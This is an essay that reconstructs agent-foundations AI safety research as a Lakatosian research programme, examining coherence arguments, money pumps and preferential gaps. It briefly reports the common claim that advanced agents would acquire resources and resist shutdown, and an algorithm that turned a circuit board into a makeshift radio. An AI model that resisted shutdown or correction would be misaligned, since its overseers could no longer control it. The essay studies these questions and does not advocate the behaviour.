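# Agent foundations research reconstructed as a Lakatosian research programme

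## What is a Lakatosian research programme, and what is agent foundations?

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, in order to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It mostly produces definitions, theorems and lists of open problems. This makes it hard to judge, because there are few experiments to consult and a correct theorem can still be about the wrong thing.

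The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) argued that scientists work within research programmes, and that these should be judged as a whole rather than one theory at a time. A research programme is a long series of theories that share a few protected assumptions and a plan for developing them. Agent foundations looks like a candidate, since its researchers have repeatedly returned to one picture of a rational agent while replacing much of the theory around it. How well it fits depends on what Lakatos meant by his terms.

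### Lakatos's scheme

Lakatos was revising the view of Karl Popper, for whom a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it false. Popper expected scientists to drop a theory once that happens, but good scientists often keep it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics for decades after they learned that it could not account for a shift in Mercury's orbit. Copernicans maintained for nearly three centuries that the earth moves, although until 1838 no instrument was good enough to detect the small apparent shift in the positions of nearby stars that this motion should produce. Lakatos thought the astronomers were right to persist.

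Logic leaves room for this, because a general theory predicts very little by itself. Newton's laws do not tell anyone what will appear in tonight's sky until someone adds where the heavenly bodies are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. Write H for the central laws, A₁ to Aₙ for the additions and O for the predicted observation:

- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore H is false, or at least one of the additions is false.

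The argument doesn't show whether H or one of the additions is at fault. In Lakatos's view, scientists settle the matter by policy. They treat H as the *hard core* of their programme and agree not to give it up. The additions form a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they may adjust or replace. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that scientists blame failures on the belt and never on the hard core. Lakatos published this in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, where he also remarked that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error. A young programme may therefore not have a settled one.

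Besides a rule about where to put the blame, a programme has a *positive heuristic*, a partly stated plan for which problems to take up next and how to develop the belt. Every programme has anomalies, results that conflict with the hard core taken together with the current belt. Researchers with a good plan list these and follow the plan instead of working on each one as it turns up, hoping that a later version of the theory will explain them.

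The account so far could excuse any amount of stubbornness, and Lakatos needed a test that some programmes fail. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), a selection from the same essay, defines the test for a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each theory keeps the unrefuted content of the one before. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. It is *empirically progressive* if observation also bears out some of these predictions. A series that is both is *progressive*, and any other series is *degenerating*. The standard example of success is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return. Logical analysis can establish theoretical progress at once, but empirical progress may take indefinitely long to show,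 and Lakatos required it only now and then. If a programme stops anticipating novel facts altogether, its researchers may have to abandon its hard core after all.

Agent foundations is not physics, which these definitions suit, but Lakatos also used the word "degenerating" outside empirical science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he first applied it to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction, a philosophical and mathematical project that predicted no observations.

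### Newton's planets

Newton's theory of gravitation was Lakatos's main example. Its hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The protective belt contains Newton's assumptions about the actual solar system, which were very inaccurate at first.

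His first model had a fixed sun shrunk to a point and a single planet, also a point. In it he could connect the inverse-square law with the elliptical orbits that Johannes Kepler had described. But Newton's own third law forbids the model. Every force has an equal and opposite counterpart, so the planet pulls on the sun as hard as the sun pulls on the planet, and the sun cannot stand still. Newton therefore let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. The correction is small but definite. With a fixed sun of mass M, a planet whose average distance (half the long diameter of its ellipse) is a takes a time T to complete its orbit, where

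T² = 4π²a³ / GM

and G is the gravitational constant. Once the sun can move, M gives way to M + m, where m is the mass of the planet. For Jupiter, the heaviest planet, this changes T² by about one part in a thousand. No astronomer had reported a discrepancy of that size and asked Newton to explain it. The problem came from a clash between his model and his core.

Newton then added more planets, each attracted only by the sun. Next he turned the points into balls, because a point with mass would have infinite density, which a tacit assumption about matter ruled out. This step was mathematically hard, and Lakatos held it responsible for delaying Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton made the balls spin and wobble before he let the planets attract one another and started to work out how they disturb each other's orbits. In Lakatos's telling, he then began to look more anxiously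 at the facts. The model explained many of them and failed to explain many others, and he went on to planets that bulge.

Newton must have known that his early versions were false. Lakatos reserved the word "model" for assumptions like these, which a scientist expects to replace and knows more or less how to replace. He thought such models were the clearest sign of a positive heuristic. A refutation of the one-planet model would have taught Newton nothing, because he already had its replacement in mind. Where the plan is explicit, Lakatos wrote, "the difficulties of the programme are mathematical rather than empirical".

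Such a plan, or heuristic, can sometimes be stated in one sentence, as when Lakatos summarised Newton's as the idea that the planets are "essentially gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". Newtonians did not have to hold to this rigidly, since planets also have electromagnetic properties that may affect their motion. Lakatos advised keeping such principles separate from the hard core, because a programme in difficulties can occasionally recover by changing its heuristic while keeping its core. He also gave programmes credit for the mathematics they stimulate, as Newton's stimulated the calculus.

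This picture is attractive, perhaps too attractive, for a field that consists largely of mathematics. Newton's plan postponed testing his theory against observation but did lead to it. A theorist who cites Lakatos to defend ignoring data for now still needs to give some account of when to stop ignoring it.

### Rational reconstruction and its hazards

The account of an orderly progression from one planet to many is a *rational reconstruction*, a history retold as a series of reasoned responses to problems. The historian starts from a theory of what counts as rational, describes the problems as the scientists saw them, and tries to show that their responses were sensible. Whatever this method can't explain is left to "external" history, which covers politics, personalities and institutions. Lakatos conceded that no theory of rationality will explain why Mendelian genetics disappeared from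 Soviet Russia in the 1950s. Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin, had the Mendelians persecuted.

Lakatos recommended writing the reconstruction first, then comparing it with what happened and criticising each in the light of the other. In the 1970 essay he did not seriously attempt the second stage, and the results are sometimes odd. For example, William Prout claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. In the main text, Lakatos wrote that Prout knew many measurements contradicted him and blamed impure samples. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave the atomic weight of chlorine as exactly 36.

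Even the Newton story is open to dispute. Hans Reichenbach, following the historian Florian Cajori, said instead that Newton delayed the *Principia* because his calculations disagreed with observation, and that he kept the manuscript in a drawer until a French expedition had remeasured the earth. If that is right, Newton was waiting for data in the episode Lakatos used to show how little data mattered. Lakatos cited Paul Feyerabend's criticism of this version, but noted that Feyerabend had offered no explanation of his own.

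The verdict of a reconstruction can also be premature. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the hereditarian alternative. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large gains in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain because the younger groups were the children and grandchildren of the older ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method.

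Both errors are easy to make about agent foundations. A reader can see a single plan in papers that people wrote for separate reasons, and the field is little more than a decade old.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) is a precedent close to AI. It reconstructs the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They state the hard core as the claim that the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning is to model them in such networks, described by their architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. The belt holds particular hypotheses, such as that a convolutional network (one that looks for the same features everywhere in an image) is a good model of human vision. Critics had objected that these networks process images in a single forward pass, unlike the brain, and need huge numbers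 of labelled examples, unlike children. Modellers responded by adding recurrent connections, which matched the timing of neural activity better, and by training networks without labels, which matched brain recordings about as well or better. Doerig and colleagues therefore describe such objections as "signposts, not roadblocks". They also cite new predictions, including artificial images, designed with the help of networks, that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than any natural image had. They judge the programme highly progressive.

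They are practitioners judging their own field, so their verdict should be treated with some caution. Their core is a claim about how best to study something rather than a law of nature, and if that is legitimate, the core of agent foundations could take the same form. But agent foundations lacks a similar supply of evidence. Neuroscientists can compare each revised network with recordings from actual brains, while nobody has a superintelligent agent to compare with a theorem.

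### Agents and expected utility

Most work in agent foundations starts from a standard model of rational choice. An *agent* takes in observations and selects actions. Its *utility function* U assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that it ranks higher. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities that it gives to the various ways the world might be before it has seen any evidence, and it revises these as observations come in. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given that action:

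EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

An *expected-utility agent* picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot assigns utility 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. It assigns probability 0.7 to the main road being clear and 0.3 to it being impassable, and it is certain that the back road will get it there late.

- Main road: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
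- Back road: 1.0 × 6 = 6

The robot takes the main road. If it had kept the same utilities but started out thinking the main road was as likely to be blocked as clear, the figures would have been 5 and 6, and it would have gone the other way.

The field's founding agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), starts from a seemingly easy way to formalise intelligence, which is to write the preferences down as a utility function and evaluate the expected utility of running the agent. It then lists what this leaves open, including which possible worlds the evaluation should include, what probabilities it should give them, and how to tell from a model of the world how well the agent has done. Earlier theorists had answered such questions for an agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it (Marcus Hutter's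 idealized agent AIXI is the best-known result), but a real machine is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

That sounds much like Newton's model of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. Expected utility's counterpart in Newton's theory is less clear. It might be like the laws of motion, which are kept through every revision, or like the one-planet model, useful for a while and due to be replaced.

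### The field from 2014 to 2025

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote their agenda as researchers at MIRI. They set out three challenges that anyone building a smarter-than-human system would face: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers to correct it, since early designs are bound to contain mistakes. They thought that the first yielded the largest number of questions on which people could make progress at once, and they divided it into four topics:

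- realistic world-models, about agents that learn and pursue goals while being part of a physical world;
- decision theory, about idealized procedures for choosing;
- logical uncertainty, about reasoning reliably with a limited capacity for deduction;
- Vingean reflection, about how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself.

To explain why this work is done with mathematics and not by building and testing systems, Soares and Fallenstein pointed to an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A search algorithm tasked with designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, turned tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A far more capable system could surprise its makers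 in far more harmful ways, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of why a design should work outside the laboratory.

Their model of such understanding was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which lays out every continuation as a branching tree and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can carry this out in full, but it defines exactly what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. They admitted that engineering has often come before theory, and claimed only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can kill people.

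Soares and Fallenstein's reasons for choosing problems fit Lakatos less neatly. In Lakatos's account, Newton chose his next problem according to what his theory needed, whereas Soares and Fallenstein chose theirs partly because of circumstances outside their theory. They looked for questions that were tractable, that few others were studying, that would help with safe systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because a lively community was already working on it.

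In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, recast the agenda in the illustrated series *Embedded Agency*. The problems were mostly the same, but the series presented them as consequences of one fact, that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The main addition was subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

MIRI's own commitment did not last. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and that it now focused on informing policymakers and the public. It gave the danger of an extinction-level catastrophe as its reason. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left in mid-2024 to continue as independent researchers. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, still called the team "a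 slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to wider discussions of agency in AI. This is a colleague's judgement in a thread about donations, but it suggests that the change of strategy was not a simple repudiation of agent foundations.

When an institution leaves a programme, that is external history in any case. Chemists abandoned Prout's programme too, and Lakatos thought they did so because it lacked quick successes, not because they had rational grounds for eliminating it.

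By 2025 the work had spread well beyond one organisation. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety listed agent foundations as an active agenda that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, optimisation, decision theory and abstraction, eventually aiming to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. The review listed several related agendas separately. Vanessa Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and a researcher who writes as Diffractor are developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents meant to cover both humans and the AI systems people want. John Wentworth, David Lorrell, Sam Eisenstat and others study how one mind's concepts could translate into another's. Other entries cover agents that modify themselves and agents that accept correction. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the boundaries between agendas are rough. By Lakatos's criteria,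 Kosoy's work belongs to the same programme as Garrabrant's if the two share a hard core and a heuristic, however a survey classifies them.

Nobody appears to have published a full account of agent foundations in Lakatos's terms. The field's founding agenda contains no explicit statement of a hard core comparable to Niels Bohr's five postulates for his theory of the atom, so any division of the field into hard core and protective belt is an interpretation of what the researchers wrote and what they declined to give up.

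## Do coherence arguments form the hard core?

Agent foundations researchers repeatedly assume that a sufficiently advanced AI system will behave as an expected-utility agent. They usually support this assumption with *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that any agent that behaves otherwise is open to a sure loss. They then argue that a very capable system would not let that happen. The mathematics is much older than worries about advanced AI. Critics have attacked how people use it, its application to machines, and the conclusions drawn from it about how such machines would behave.

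### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can sum up an agent's preferences. Their agent compares *lotteries*, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1.) Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, so that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms:

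- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y.

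The delivery robot's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 could come from preferences of this kind. Its best outcome, arriving on time, is assigned utility 1, and its worst, not arriving, is assigned 0. The robot then chooses between certainly arriving late and a gamble that gets it there on time with probability p and not at all otherwise. The axioms guarantee a single value of p above which it takes the gamble and below which it chooses to arrive late. If that value is 0.6, arriving late has utility 0.6. Multiplying all three utilities by ten gives the original figures and doesn't change the robot's choices.

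This modest result doesn't imply that the robot calculates anything or that it ought to care about punctuality, and it doesn't involve losing money.

People violate independence readily. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. (Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI.) Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). No utility function permits both. The first preference requires

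U($1m) > 0.9 · U($5m) + 0.1 · U($0)

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 · U($0) to each gives

0.5 · U($1m) + 0.5 · U($0) > 0.45 · U($5m) + 0.55 · U($0)

But this implies that the agent prefers 2A to 2B. The second pair of gambles is a coin toss for the chance to play the first pair, and independence requires the agent's preference to be the same with or without the toss.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

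An agent can break an axiom without obviously harming itself. To find the harm, theorists look for a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Suppose an agent starts with A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to exchange any option for one it prefers.

| The agent holds | It swaps for | Because it prefers | Total paid |
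|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C to A | $1 |
| C | B | B to C | $2 |
| B | A | A to B | $3 |

After three trades the agent has A again and $3 less, and it is willing to repeat the trades. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, involves no swindler. A person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

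In this literature's terms, the agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Yudkowsky constructs a money pump for the Allais preferences too. A switch starts at A. In a minute, a coin flip will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays whichever gamble in the first pair the switch selects. Since the agent prefers 2B to 2A, it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin flip lets it play, it then prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

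An agent that foresaw its change of mind could have kept both cents. Philosophers therefore look for money pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance. Thornley reports that Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on the subject has such arguments for all four axioms, though the case for continuity is weaker than the others. An agent that violates continuity may pay a cent to remove a risk whether the risk is one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion. This is odd, but each payment removes a risk, so it is not a sure loss.

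A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone with inconsistent beliefs, as a money pump does for someone with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and will trade at those odds. A bookmaker sells them a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 60 cents and another that pays $1 on tails for 70 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the customer loses 30 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. Similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose probability for two events together doesn't equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody sensible buys and sells at the same price, and treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent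 wants more of something rather than less.

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. The theorem is about policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. As Thornley states it, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. This connects loss with expected utility, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

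### From losses to machines

Thornley traces the application of coherence arguments to AI back to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro wanted to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" (ways a system loses resources for no benefit) instead of from axioms. In his account, a system that already has goals would notice that it was wasting resources, rewrite its goals as a utility function, and protect that function from change. Thornley objects that Omohundro left out completeness and continuity, and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity, a stronger condition.

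Yudkowsky's argument is more intuitive. He imagines a hospital administrator called Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert spends $1 million on a procedure that saves one life while turning down $100,000 for a machine that would save three, he could move the money and save more people. Once he can no longer save more people by moving money, an observer can describe him as buying lives at a consistent price, except where an option is too large for his remaining budget. This is true even though Robert may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one. Yudkowsky argues that the same holds for any agent that does as well as possible at anything, so an observer can assign consistent values to whatever it is pursuing.

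He argues that real AI systems will fall short of perfect coherence because it usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much smarter than people, they probably won't be able to spot where it is still incoherent. His "interim answer" is therefore that such a machine would look from outside like an expected utility maximizer, at least approximately and barring special cases.

Thornley sets out the general argument in three steps:

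1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

People usually go on to say that such agents will gather resources and resist being shut down. Only the first step of this argument could be a theorem. The second step, that training will remove exploitable behaviour or that the machines will remove it themselves, is a bridging claim about how machines develop, which mathematics about preferences cannot establish.

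### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even the conclusion is nearly empty. Take any agent at all, and let π be its policy, so that π(h) is the action it takes after a history h of everything that has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. If the world can end early, the agent might gain by deviating from π to last longer, so the definition must also give it nothing after its first deviation. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Nobody can money-pump it, and it doesn't try to acquire the world's resources.

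*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The construction also undermines the money pump argument, because the agent that paid $3 to get back to A may have enjoyed the trip. Katja Grace, who gives her own version of Shah's argument in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares the agent to a traveller who takes a flight and comes home. The traveller has paid the airline and ended up back where they started, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them.

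This also weakens the common warning that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. The warning is plausible if the error concerns something like whether people's experiences have to be real. But if the utility function is an enormous list of histories, and the error wrongly counts as good one history in which somebody stubs a toe, there is little reason to expect catastrophe.

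*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but maintains that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace's title names a possible link, a "force", which can push a system toward goal-directed behavior without guaranteeing that it gets there. For example, suppose an assistant mostly tries to finish its tasks but has a few habits that undo its own work. By its own standards it has a reason to drop those habits, and dropping them makes it more single-minded. However, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The twitching robot has no such preferences, so the force does not act on it.

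I think the more persuasive reply, and the one that matters for actual systems, would be about training, and it needs no theorem. Developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards behaviour that scores well, and they now apply it to language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If the score depends on the result, a system that wanders in circles does worse than one that goes straight there. A utility function that assigns value to the circling itself remains logically possible, but this sort of training would tend to remove it. The reply works only because it adds a fact about what developers reward, which is the kind of additional premise Shah said the argument needed.

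### What has to be coherent

Part of the trouble is that people use "coherent" to mean several things. A person's beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and anyone whose beliefs don't is vulnerable to Dutch books. Preferences are coherent, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, if they satisfy the four axioms at a single moment, including for choices the agent may never face. Coherent behaviour is a third thing, because behaviour unfolds over time and an observer sees only the choices the agent actually faces.

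Whether behaviour counts as coherent depends on what the observer takes the agent's preferences to be about. If they are about states of the world at an instant, a passenger who pays to travel from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose has acted incoherently. This reading is too restrictive, since people do care about how things come about. If the preferences are about whole histories, the passenger may have wanted the trip itself, but then any behaviour can count as coherent. Yudkowsky mostly avoids the problem by stipulating what his characters want, such as fruit or lives saved, and says outright that logic doesn't prove they must want it.

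Arbital distinguishes theorems that link incoherence to dominated strategies from theorems that map a coherent set of beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind, and losses do not appear in it.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. He reviews the cited results and finds that none shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Several are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem assumes completeness, which Thornley thinks is the axiom to doubt.

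An agent can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, as most people are between two pots of ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer that pot. Or it may have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent that has to choose may pick arbitrarily, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that it has no gaps.

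The standard money pump against gaps needs three options. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows both offers in advance.

| First choice | Second choice | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg and the dollar | None | A |
| Swap for the album | Keep the album | B |
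| Swap for the album | Swap for the egg alone | A− |

The agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require it to make both, which would lose it a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album, so it can't lose the dollar and still has its preferential gap.

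The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never will, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B, but the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent with foresight would not have turned down A for this choice.

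If he is right, the problem also affects the arguments for other axioms. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Shah replied with a small theorem in the discussion under Thornley's essay. It assigns every pair of possible worlds a number representing how much an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, or someone could profit by leading it around the cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility. Shah himself pointed out that giving every pair a number assumes completeness without saying so. By the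 end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated. The search for such results continued, and LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

Escaping one pump, though, isn't the same as doing well over many choices. Picture an agent that wants apples and oranges and has no rate of exchange between them. A coin is about to land. On heads, someone will offer it three oranges for one apple, and on tails three apples for one orange. If it refuses both offers, it breaks no rule of Thornley's. But before the toss, a plan to accept both promises an average gain of one apple and one orange:

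- Apples: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +1
- Oranges: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1

An agent that judges plans by these averages should accept both offers. More generally, if it can randomise and always picks a plan that no other plan beats on both counts, its plan is also the best for some fixed weighting of apples against oranges. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator example illustrates the same point. If Robert won't weigh children against the elderly consistently, he could move the money and save more of one group without losing any of the other.

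This reply counts against an agent that refuses every hard trade, but it doesn't show that gaps must disappear. The agent can plan to accept both offers and still have no view on whether an apple is worth an orange, and a different set of offers might lead it to a different weighting. Judging plans by average quantities also assumes something close to independence, one of the axioms in dispute. The older post *Why you must maximize expected utility* raised a similar doubt, asking what would be irrational about violating an axiom only where nobody could take advantage, though its author eventually sided with expected utility.

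### Do capable systems stop losing?

Philosophers generally use money pumps to argue that rationality requires satisfying an axiom. In AI safety, the conclusion has to be that advanced systems will in fact satisfy it, and this depends mainly on the second step of the argument, the bridge.

One reason for doubt is that a money pump does no harm unless somebody operates it. The operator would have to know the system's preferences, control the things it wants and have a reason to exploit it. Most exploitation relies instead on lies or threats, and even perfectly consistent preferences are no defence against either. Developers with limited time might do better to teach a system to recognise fraud.

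Successful organisations also tolerate cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board therefore has the same preferences as the agent that lost $3 a cycle. Yet companies in competitive markets still decide by majority vote.

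Self-correction is also difficult, because an agent can see that its preferences cost it money and still object to every particular repair. Suppose the earlier agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is designing a successor without the cycle. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, for example, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the present agent regards as paying to be worse off.

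Yudkowsky's essay responds to the problem of the missing operator by letting the cent stand for time or effort, which the agent loses by going round the cycle whether or not anyone else profits. Losses of that kind are common, and training that rewards results should reduce them, particularly in situations that come up often. This supports a weaker bridging claim, that training will make systems more nearly coherent where incoherence causes such losses. It gives no assurance about rare situations, and it leaves open whether training would have anything left to fix in a system that has gaps in its preferences and a sensible rule for handling them.

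### A thesis or a reason for one?

If coherence arguments were the hard core, researchers would have to defend them against every objection. Instead, they have mostly treated the arguments as replaceable. In the discussion with Thornley, Shah said that nobody can argue for danger from AI through coherence theorems alone, but that there are plausible arguments for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed that don't depend on coherence. Researchers can therefore give up the theorems and keep much of the picture of the agent.

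The order of Yudkowsky's reasoning points the same way. He notes that the Allais preferences violate an axiom of expected utility, infers that there ought to be a dominated strategy somewhere, and then finds one. In a footnote he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. *Why you must maximize expected utility* was likewise written by someone who had become convinced of its thesis without knowing of any source that came close to explaining why it was true. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also starts from expected utility.

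Some evidence does favour placing coherence arguments in the hard core. Yudkowsky calls expected utility an interim answer, and he justifies this by the number of theorems that point to it and to none of its competitors. He talks about it as a well-supported conclusion rather than a hard core adopted by decision. Newtonians could later justify their decision by pointing to the predicted return of a comet. Agent foundations has had no comparable prediction, so coherence arguments have had to provide some of the justification that predictions gave Newton's programme. That makes them more important than an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis, even though they are reasons for a core thesis and not the thesis itself.

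The bridging claim comes closer to being a hard core. No theorem supports it, and the word "sufficiently" protects it from most evidence. If an AI system shows circular preferences, defenders can reply that it was not yet advanced enough.

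## Which assumptions do researchers keep when results tell against them?

For Lakatos, a thesis belongs to a programme's hard core if researchers blame something else when a result tells against the theory, and if they regard a colleague who drops the thesis as having left the programme. Newton's law of gravitation meets both conditions, but his assumption that planets are points does not. A list of what agent foundations researchers believe would not identify their hard core, because scientists also believe many things they would readily give up.

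Most of the anomalies in agent foundations are theorems rather than observations. A researcher specifies how a good agent should behave, then proves that the standard model of an agent can't behave that way. The proof doesn't establish which assumption to give up, just as the shift in Mercury's orbit didn't.

### Four candidates

The researchers' texts suggest four theses that might make up the core:

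- Coherence arguments show that any sufficiently advanced agent must maximise expected utility.
- It is right to treat advanced AI as an idealized expected-utility agent.
- Agency is one thing, whatever the agent is made of, and it has a compact mathematical theory.
- People must understand agents conceptually before they engineer powerful ones.

The claim about coherence already looks expendable, since people who use coherence arguments have said that the case for danger from AI doesn't depend on them.

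Treating AI as an idealized expected-utility agent can mean three things. It may be a forecast of how AI systems will behave. It may be a limiting case that real machines approach as they become more capable, much as real gases approach the ideal gas as they get thinner. Or it may be a norm for what designers should aim for. A result can discredit the norm without counting against the forecast, because machines might become such agents even if nobody should build them.

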